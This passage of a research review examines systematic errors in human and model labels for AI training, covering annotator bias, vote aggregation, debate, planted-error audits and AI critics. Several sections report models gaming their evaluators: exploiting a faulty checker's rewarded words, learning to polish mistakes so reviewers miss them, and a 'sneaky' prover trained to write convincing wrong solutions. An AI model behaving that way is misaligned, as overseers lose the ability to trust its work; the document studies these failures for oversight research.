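| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | People | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues estimated these figures without having anyone recheck the answers. They ran Cleanlab, software that flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions, and divided the number of flagged labels by the total. This method can catch mistakes such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. It is poorly suited to systematic errors, because a model trained on those errors will reproduce them. For example, if annotators accept 65% of fluent misleading texts, the correct labels on the other 35% are the ones that will disagree with the model's predictions.

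The high figures are also doubtful because HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred, whereas Pan and colleagues' approach scores answers one at a time. An annotator may rightly prefer a poor answer to a worse one, and the "preferred" label might then look like a mistake when the poor answer is scored alone. A low figure doesn't show that labels are accurate either, but Pan and colleagues use it to justify treating three of the datasets as reliable ground truth in their experiments.

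Their theory does allow the error rate to depend on the text. They write it as ρ(x), the probability that the label for text x is wrong, and split the expected training loss (the quantity that training reduces) into two parts:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the true label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels

When ρ(x) is above one half, as with the fluent misleading texts, training puts more weight on the wrong label than on the true one. Pan and colleagues propose leaving out labels that conflict with those of similar texts. When they flipped 20% of the labels in HelpSteer, this method cut the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063. However, by their description, the flips depended only on whether the original label was positive or negative, not on the text. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors look like a genuine pattern. For instance, if annotators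 accept most fluent misleading texts, the method could discard the few labels that correctly reject them.

### Shifts that annotators share

Working conditions can also cause systematic errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about violence and abuse, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If these annotators provide a share f of the labels, and stress raises their probability of preferring such an answer by δ, the probability across all labels rises by f × δ.

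If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall shift is three points. The more comforting of two equally good answers then appears to be preferred 53% to 47%, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. Training would raise its odds by 27% with λ at 0.5, and would more than triple them with λ at 0.1. A three-point shift won't reverse a strong preference, but it could decide many close comparisons in the same direction.

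Hiring more people in the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than the headcount suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics, in which n is the number of people in a group and c is the correlation between their answers:

effective number of annotators = total number / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't cause the three-point shift, which would remain if the annotators' answers were independent and the same number of them were under stress.

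All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, not evidence that it has happened. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge that little direct evidence exists on people who compare chatbot answers. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, requires records that only the companies have.

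### Whether a capable model copies its teachers' mistakes

The calculations assume that a model learns only from its labels. A large language model has already learned a great deal before it is trained on labels, which may help it resist some label errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) examined this by training stronger models on labels from weaker ones, as an analogy for people who might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The stronger models could outperform the weaker models that labeled their data, and the strongest reproduced fewer of the labeling mistakes than smaller ones did.

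*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains such gains by differences in what the teacher and student get right. In its example, a student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher that is 70% accurate, if the student already gets right some of what the teacher gets wrong and learns from the teacher in other areas. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the size of the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher after training.

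*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests three kinds of label error in an artificial setting: random noise, mistakes that the student model could reproduce perfectly from features it already had, and a mixture of the two. It concludes that the structure of the mistakes plays a major role alongside the accuracy of the labels, and conjectures that much depends on how easily the student can imitate the mistakes.

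This makes errors caused by style a concern, because a language model can easily recognise a confident tone and learn that annotators approve of it. A tired annotator's slips follow no such rule. Access to the facts may not protect the model either, since Liang and colleagues' marketplace chatbot had the product details and still learned to claim features that were missing. However, the teachers in the weak-to-strong experiments were smaller language models, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

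### Errors that a model can exploit

Recent experiments on mathematics and programming show what happens when a model's behaviour affects how often its evaluator is wrong. In these experiments, an automatic checker rather than a person determines whether an answer earns a reward, so researchers can deliberately add errors to the checker and still know which answers are right.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that moderate random noise slowed training but hardly changed the final result. A checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the right number did more harm. By about the fiftieth training step, it accepted almost all of the model's wrong answers. Since nearly every answer then earned a reward, the model had little to learn from, and its progress stalled. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular word, the model stopped improving at a mediocre level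 if the word was "Certainly", and its performance collapsed if the word was "python".

A recurring error is much less harmful if the model can't exploit it. The same paper found that one such error only delayed training, as random noise does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes another case, in which faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the model's training score, but its accuracy on new problems did not change, and the share of wrong programs among those accepted did not grow over 800 steps.

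Tolerance for wrong labels also varies considerably. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), results in most settings stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the labels corrupted. A Qwen model tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science problems, but less than 50% on graph problems. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a case in which the wrong answers in the key came from the model's own mistakes. In that case, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

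These results may be too optimistic when applied to human labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that real noise is often systematic and ambiguous, and that wrong answer keys are harder to fix at scale than faulty checkers. A trained model could probably also exploit human annotators' tendency to favor assertive text.

### Why the remaining mistakes are harder to catch

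In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that carry out safety research, focusing on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that training on human feedback for such tasks makes work look correct to human judges without necessarily making it correct. Mistakes that reviewers notice get a low reward, so the mistakes that survive training will resemble the ones reviewers miss.

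Training on reviewers' labels can raise the share of mistakes they miss while lowering the number they miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model makes 100 mistakes, 80 plain and 20 polished. Reviewers catch 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the polished ones, so they miss 26. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 8 plain and 18 polished mistakes remain. Reviewers would miss about 17 of these 26, so the share they miss rises from 26% to 65%, even though the number falls from 26 to about 17.

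The outcome is worse if the model learns to polish its mistakes instead of avoiding them. If 30 of the plain mistakes that training removed came back in polished form, reviewers would miss about 44 mistakes, compared with 26 before training. The rise in false acceptance that Wen and colleagues measured looks more like this case, because they compared questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

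Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why people may struggle to check AI-generated research. AI systems may make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They may use arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. Evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Ten papers supporting a system's safety are much weaker evidence if they share a doubtful assumption, and reviewers with the same biases may not notice it.

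This argument is about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They note that later work usually corrects scientific mistakes, but think the correction may come too late in safety research, because developers could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its assessment.

### An allowance for unknown errors

Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, who is also one of Bowkis's co-authors, asks in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) whether a training method could work despite systematic errors if they were few enough. He assumes that people judge wrongly on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Asking the same question repeatedly can deal with random errors, but dealing with systematic errors requires reaching the conclusion through different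 questions.

The fraction means little without saying which questions it covers. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts. For 100 polished texts, annotators give the wrong label 70% of the time, and for the other 900 they do so 5% of the time. The overall error rate is (70 + 45) / 1,000, or 11.5%. But if training shifts the model towards polished text, the rate increases even though the annotators judge each kind of text exactly as well as before:

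| Polished texts as a share of the model's output | Overall label error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 70% |

An audit before training would correctly find 11.5% but would not predict what happened afterward. Irving makes the same point by distinguishing the questions people normally receive from those that arise after training. Trained systems might concentrate on strange questions that are rare in ordinary life, and these could then make up most of what people have to judge.

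His proposal builds on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite sides and a person judges. In his version, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may also choose a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. When the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice defends the chatbot's claim that a trial found standing desks helpful, and her case depends on the judge finding the trial's description convincing. Bob can change the answer to no for questions of the form "does this description sound genuine?" Alice then needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the description sounds, such as an entry in a register of trials. If both debaters had unlimited ability, she could win only with an argument that holds up under any set of errors Bob is allowed to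 introduce.

Bob can't write out his rule for every possible question, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. The debaters ask Cliff about one question at a time and reset him after each, so that he can't adapt his answers to the debate. They also try him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving is unsure how well the guarantee holds for debaters with limited ability.

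Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no correct answers to compare people's judgements with. Another worry in the discussion was that Bob could use a tiny allowance on just the questions that matter to the case, so Alice might lose even when she was right.

Irving replied that for some questions a team of experts with more time could provide better answers, which would give some idea of ε if one also knows which questions to sample. That would work for the desk trial, but it helps less with questions that experts also get wrong. He also suggested increasing ε until the debates stop making useful progress and then reducing it slightly, though he admitted that this "isn't amazing". Doing this would show how large an allowance the method can tolerate, but people's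 real error rate could still be higher.

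## Combining several annotators when there is no answer key

Developers without gold labels often ask several people to label each text and combine their answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. Developers can also estimate how reliable each annotator is, or ask annotators how sure they are or what they expect other people to say. All of these methods can reduce random errors, but mistakes that most annotators share are much harder to correct.

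### When a majority vote helps

Suppose five annotators each judge a text correctly with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 75%, the vote is right about 90% of the time. If p is 35%, it is right only about 24% of the time. An accuracy of 35% is realistic for convincing false text, since annotators in one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers. Larger panels increase both effects:

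| Accuracy of one annotator | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 35% | 24% | 6% |

A real batch mixes easy and hard texts. Suppose annotators are 85% accurate on ordinary texts, which make up 80% of the batch, and 35% accurate on polished misleading texts, which make up the other 20%. Their average accuracy is 75%, but a majority vote of five is right on only 83% of the batch, compared with 90% if they were 75% accurate on every text. With 25 annotators, the figure falls to 81%, and it approaches 80% as the panel grows, because the vote becomes almost always right on the ordinary texts and almost always wrong on the polished ones. A developer who saw overall accuracy rise from 75% to 83% with five annotators might not notice that it had fallen from 35% to 24% on the polished texts, which matter most.

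MIT News reports a study in which the average rating of 10 to 15 ordinary readers matched fact-checkers' judgements of news stories as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another, even though the readers saw only headlines and lead sentences. But those stories were not written by a model trained to win readers' approval, and a group can agree with fact-checkers overall while still misjudging the few most convincing falsehoods.

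### How many independent opinions a panel contains

In the mixed batch, annotators' mistakes cluster on the polished texts, so any two annotators' mistakes have a correlation of about 0.21. By the formula Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for the effective number of annotators, the five annotators are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.21), or about 2.7, independent annotators. At this correlation, the panel would be equivalent to fewer than five independent annotators no matter how many people the developer added.

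Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the mistakes of model judges are. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

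The nine-model panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, as each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so using better models as judges may not make the judges more independent.

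Kohli also estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators on three datasets of this kind. This suggests that people's mistakes overlap less than models' do, but the estimate may be too favourable to people because the gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. If most of them were misled on a question, their wrong answer would count as correct. A high effective number of annotators also doesn't show that the majority is right.

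### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when the correct answers are unknown. They developed the method for patient records, where observers may record different answers about the same patient. Researchers now use it widely for crowdsourced labels, and Toloka, a data-labeling company, includes it in its Crowd-Kit software.

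In an invented example, five annotators judge ten texts, five sound and five misleading. Ann and Ben judge all ten correctly. Cal, Dee and Eli each make one mistake on a sound text and one on a misleading text, and these six mistakes fall on six different texts. All three also happen to judge text 10 to be sound, although it is misleading. The majority is therefore right on nine texts and wrong on text 10.

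1. **Guess the labels.** The method starts from the majority vote, which labels six texts as sound and four as misleading.
2. **Estimate each annotator's error table.** Judged against these labels, Ann and Ben each rejected one of the six sound texts and none of the misleading texts got past them. Cal, Dee and Eli each rejected one of the six sound texts and accepted one of the four misleading ones.
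3. **Recalculate the labels.** The method multiplies each label's overall frequency by the probability of the votes if that label were correct. For text 10, this gives:

   sound: 0.6 × (1/6)² × (5/6)³ ≈ 0.00965

   misleading: 0.4 × 1² × (1/4)³ ≈ 0.00625

The probability that text 10 is misleading is now 0.00625 / (0.00965 + 0.00625), or about 39%.
4. **The steps repeat.** The next error tables count text 10 as 39% misleading and 61% sound. This makes Ann and Ben look more accurate, so their votes count for more. The probability that text 10 is misleading rises to 78%, then 98%, and settles close to 100%.

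The method overturned a three-to-two vote without an answer key because Cal, Dee and Eli made most of their mistakes on different texts. On those texts, the other annotators outvoted whichever of them was wrong, which exposed the error.

Now suppose that the same three people share a blind spot for polished text:

| Texts | Correct label | Ann and Ben | Cal, Dee and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sound | Sound | Accept | Accept |
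| 2 plain misleading | Misleading | Reject | Reject |
| 3 polished misleading | Misleading | Reject | Accept |

The majority labels eight texts as sound. Measured against those labels, Cal, Dee and Eli make no errors, while Ann and Ben seem to reject three of the eight sound texts. The method therefore rates the three annotators who were fooled as reliable and the two careful ones as unreliable. When it recalculates the labels using these ratings, they stay the same, and it assigns a 100% probability that the polished texts are sound.

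A better starting guess would not reliably fix this, because the wrong labels fit the votes better than the correct ones. The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, three people are unlikely to accept the same three misleading texts, so the method favors the explanation that the texts are sound. With the best-fitting error tables for each set of labels, the votes in this example are about 4.2 times as probable under the wrong labels as under the correct ones. Collecting more labels strengthens the support for the wrong answer, and with 100 texts in the same proportions the votes are more than a million times as probable under the wrong labels.

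Kohli's results show that Dawid and Skene's method may gain little over a majority vote when the judges' errors overlap. On the main dataset, the method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. It did better on one other dataset, with 89.5% against 88.7%, and made almost no difference on the remaining two. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy, which requires gold labels, gave only 72.2% on the main dataset.

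### Allowing for a shared bias

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method that accounts for the possibility that people agree because they share a bias. In their example, an annotator wrongly prefers the longer of two answers, and two reviewers who also favour long answers approve the label. A system that assumes the reviewers are independent counts the second approval as further evidence that the label is correct.

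If reviewers approve a wrong label more often than they reject it, adding reviews can raise a system's confidence in that label without limit. Suppose a system assumes that each reviewer is right 75% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds in favour of a label by three, and each rejection divides them by three. If reviewers approve 65% of wrong labels on polished text, 100 reviews of a wrong label will typically bring 65 approvals and 35 rejections. The system would then multiply the odds in favour of the wrong label by 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion.

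Yang and colleagues model the probability of approval as σ(w + b) for a correct label and σ(−w + b) for a wrong one. Here w is how well reviewers can tell correct labels from wrong ones, b is how strongly a shared bias favours the label, and σ turns the sum into a probability. If w is 1.1 and there is no bias, reviewers approve a correct label 75% of the time. If w is still 1.1 but b is 2.2, they also approve a wrong label 75% of the time, so the approval rate cannot distinguish the two cases, however many reviews are collected.

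The method tracks both explanations, then accepts the label, requests another review, requests a new label, sends the text to an arbitrator or leaves it unresolved. A new label can help where another review would not, for instance if the bias affects labeling and reviewing differently. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the combined cost of mistakes and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. In a test on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it made no labeling errors and its cost was 2.67% lower than that version's.

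These gains are modest, and the method's guarantee assumes that the developer already knows how strong each bias is. Estimating those strengths would usually require gold labels for similar texts. The developer also has to list the possible biases in advance, so a bias that nobody has thought of could still skew the results.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Another option is to give more weight to more confident annotators. If two people reject a text with 95% confidence and three accept it with 60%, adding up the confidence scores gives 1.90 for rejection and 1.80 for acceptance, so the minority wins. This helps if the people who have checked the facts are also the most confident.

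Annotators' confidence may not track their accuracy when misleading text is fluent. If three annotators wrongly accept a text with 90% confidence and two reject it with 60% confidence, weighting votes by confidence gives 2.70 to 1.20, and the wrong majority wins by more than it would in an unweighted vote. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in experiments by Clark and colleagues and by Sabouri and colleagues.

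Weighting votes by confidence can make the combined label less accurate. If annotators are independent and their stated confidence c is accurate, the best weight for each vote is ln[c / (1 − c)]. One person who is 99% confident then has a weight of 4.60, more than the combined 4.24 of five people who are 70% confident. If that person is confident because they found a fabricated statistic convincing, their mistaken vote outweighs five correct ones.

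Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* that votes and accurate confidence ratings alone cannot always identify the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfectly rational people. This is because two questions can produce exactly the same votes and confidence ratings but have different answers.

### Asking annotators to predict the vote

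Prelec and colleagues propose also asking people how they expect others to answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, if 60% of annotators call a text accurate but the average prediction was 75%, the rule chooses "inaccurate", because it got 40% of the votes when only 25% were predicted.

To see why this might work, suppose 90% of annotators would accept a text of this kind if it were accurate and 60% would if it were misleading, so the majority accepts it either way. An annotator who knows these figures but thinks the text is equally likely to be accurate or misleading will predict that 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of annotators accept it. Any other uncertain annotator will also predict between 60% and 90%. If the text is misleading, the actual share will be about 60%, which is below nearly everyone's prediction.

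The table applies Prelec and colleagues' numerical example to two texts with the same votes and confidence:

| | Misleading text | Sound text |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who accept it | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who accept | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who reject | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted acceptance | 81% | 42% |

A majority vote and a confidence-weighted vote accept both texts. The surprisingly popular rule accepts the second but rejects the first, because fewer people accepted the first than expected.

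The proof makes strong assumptions. Annotators must know how people would vote if the text were sound and how they would vote if it were misleading. Their private evidence must be independent once the truth is fixed, the group must be very large, and at least some people must give the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues show that the rule can still work when these assumptions don't fully hold. For example, people who find the prediction too difficult may guess an even split, which moves the result closer to a majority vote. But the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so it can't help if nobody has noticed that a text is misleading.

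In practice, the rule depends on a minority who know the right answer and realise that most people don't. "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think," Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind*. An annotator who looks up the invented standing-desk trial and finds nothing may well expect others not to check. Someone who rejects the answer because it seems vaguely suspicious has less reason to expect disagreement. If 65% of annotators accept the answer and they expected only 60% to do so, the rule accepts it too.

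The rule can also overturn a correct majority. If 80% of annotators accept a sound text, but they had predicted that 85% would because people usually accept this kind of text, the rule rejects it. With only five annotators, a single vote can decide the result because it changes the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

### How well the surprisingly popular rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions with confidence ratings, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. These figures imply that the confidence-weighted vote made about 15% fewer errors than the majority vote.

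The art prices show how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared bias. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, while the professionals' majority vote was right only 10% of the time. Most professionals reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote amplified this caution. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

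Some of the questions were unusually well suited to the rule. The capitals task asked whether each state's largest city was its capital, a question many people get wrong in the same way, and the rule cut errors there by 48%. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in a pilot, but the rule cut errors by only 14%. This was the only test with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the participants most similar to the people who often label AI text. They predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other tests, so the rule had little information to use.

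Results for future events are weaker. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the rule to 256 American football games. Their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* explains that a coding error had affected the results for people who rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, then ran three preregistered studies:

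| Predictions and participants | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, top fifth on a quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, perfect quiz score | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

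The rule did worst among the football students and the self-rated election experts, and slightly better than the alternatives among people with good quiz scores. These gains are too small to show that the rule is better. In the football quiz group, the difference between 60.2% and 59.0% is 2.5 games out of 216. The rule may work better for labeling existing texts than for predicting games, because somebody can already know the answer. Still, the results suggest that developers should test annotators' knowledge rather than rely on their self-rated expertise.

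### Paying annotators without an answer key

Predictions can also help developers decide how to pay people. If annotators earn more for agreeing with the majority, someone who spots a subtle falsehood may lose money by reporting it. Peer prediction methods compare an annotator's answers with other people's in ways intended to make honesty pay. One of them, Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, rewards accurate predictions of the vote and scores each answer by:

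ln(actual share of votes / predicted share of votes)

In the example where 60% accept a text and people predicted 75%, "inaccurate" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25), or about 0.47, and "accurate" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −0.22. Prelec and colleagues suggest using this payment to discourage people from manipulating the surprisingly popular rule, for instance by entering a falsely low prediction for the answer they want to win. The payment encourages annotators to report what they believe, but those who have been fooled may still honestly report the wrong answer.

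### Little evidence on misleading AI text

Few, if any, published tests seem to compare these methods on human labels of misleading AI-generated text. Kohli tested combining model judges, mostly on short sentence pairs. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also combined language models' answers, using the correlations between them, and examined why older methods based on people's predictions can fail with models. Neither result shows whether human annotators can predict when others will be fooled. Wen and colleagues' experiment could have tested this, but as described it asked annotators only for their own verdicts and confidence.

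The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists the value of weighting answers by confidence, and of pooling several annotators' answers, as open questions for training AI systems. It suggests giving less weight either to a person's uncertain answers or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A developer could identify such people only by comparing some of their answers with gold labels.

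Unclear categories may also cause difficulty. In the audit of machine-written claims in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, three annotators judged each text. All the annotators were computer-science students with experience in language processing, but their agreement was only fair to low, partly because one text could combine several misleading strategies. Dawid and Skene's method would still assign each text a most likely strategy and treat reasonable differences of interpretation as annotator errors.

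## Testing annotators with planted errors, and helping them with AI critiques

Developers can measure how often annotators accept misleading text by planting errors in some texts and counting how many the annotators miss. Researchers at OpenAI published three studies that used this method between 2022 and 2024. Two also tested critics, language models that write comments on the faults in a text. The critics helped people find planted errors, but they also reported faults that did not exist.

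### Making a text wrong on purpose

A tester adds an error to a correct text and records the error. Annotators then judge the altered text along with others, and the share of planted errors they accept is their false acceptance rate for errors of that kind. The test also needs unaltered texts, since an annotator who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It needs enough planted errors to estimate the rate precisely, because the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way if annotators accept 40 out of 100, but about 19 if they accept 10 out of 25.

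Someone also has to check that each planted error is present. In the audit of machine-written claims described earlier, about one in six did not contain the falsehood that the model was supposed to include.

Attention checks are items with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to tick "inaccurate". They resemble planted errors but identify annotators who are not reading, and an annotator who passes them may still miss a polished falsehood. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, nearly always caught the mismatched answers but missed most factual errors.

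### Summaries written to mislead

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's contractors summarise one aspect of a story, news report or encyclopedia article. The same contractor wrote both an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary needed a serious flaw that was slow to find, such as contradicting a detail buried in the text or leaving out something that readers easily overlook. The contractor also wrote a critique naming the flaw.

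Other contractors, who had not seen the text, then listed every fault they could find in an honest summary, a misleading one or one written by a language model. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques by the same model, which they could adopt or edit. There was no time limit, and the researchers asked the contractors to work long enough to find every possible fault at least 90% of the time. The person who wrote each misleading summary later checked whether the contractors had found the planted flaw and whether their objections were valid.

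| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid objections | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The figures in the first row each have a standard error of five points, which would fit roughly 80 to 100 summaries in each condition. The 18-point gain is about two and a half times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. (A missed flaw is not quite a false acceptance, because an annotator could overlook it and still mark the summary down for something else.)

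Saunders and colleagues point out that the share of objections that were valid hardly changed. But because people raised more objections overall, the number of invalid ones grew from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, based on the figures in the table.

The planted flaws matter because the results on the model's own summaries are harder to interpret. With critiques, people objected to 78% of those summaries, compared with 54% without, and the summaries' average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. People may have found more real faults or accepted more bad suggestions. The researchers acknowledge that, without a gold label, a misleading critique of a good summary can look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

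The critic was trained on critiques written by the same pool of contractors, so it may have tended to miss some of the same flaws they did. Its written critiques also didn't reflect everything it could detect. When the researchers used the model to pick the better of two summaries, its yes-or-no judgement of whether a summary had flaws worked better than its critiques. Larger models did not close this gap.

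### Bugs planted in computer code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to programming in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They had access to a critic model and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers used most of the altered programs to train a new critic, CriticGPT, and kept some for testing. The paper's data totals imply that the training set contained about 7,300 altered programs.

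CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since surpassed. The researchers trained it with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of critiques. Because the contractors knew what the planted bug was, they agreed with one another more often about whether a critique mentioned it than about whether the critique was complete or petty.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data reviewed the programs themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time alone would therefore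 probably not have enabled the contractors to catch as many bugs as the models did.

The researchers tested people and CriticGPT together on a second set of programs, which contained ChatGPT's own bugs. Each person started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them.

| Reviewer | Completeness of the review | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
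| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which probably explains why the teams reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But the teams still reported more invented bugs than people without help, so they probably missed some of the critic's mistakes. Other contractors, who did not know the source of a review, preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 62.8% of comparisons and the team's to a person's in 60.4%. Judging by the margins of error, each figure is based on a little over 400 comparisons, so the difference between them is not statistically significant.

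In one of the paper's samples, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT made the useful comment that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, but it overstated how serious several other issues in the program were.

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of:

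reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real errors but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between the two would produce the best training labels.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractors agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and contractors may sometimes have accepted a mistaken critique.

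An experiment with independent gold labels was less encouraging. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem passed the tests, and they could not run the code. An early critic's comments on both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had needed many attempts to get ChatGPT to solve these problems, and the critic could not spot the bugs in the failed attempts. ChatGPT had made these bugs itself, so this result may be a better guide to hard cases than the results on planted bugs.

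### Solutions trained to be wrong but convincing

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the errors, hoping these would be closer to the errors models make on their own. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions to grade-school math problems, though their main aim was to make correct solutions easier to check.

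The method uses two models. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, typically a much smaller model, scores how likely each one is to be correct. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover it should write correct solutions that score well, and as a "sneaky" prover it should write wrong solutions that score well. If V is the verifier's score minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem, the reward is:

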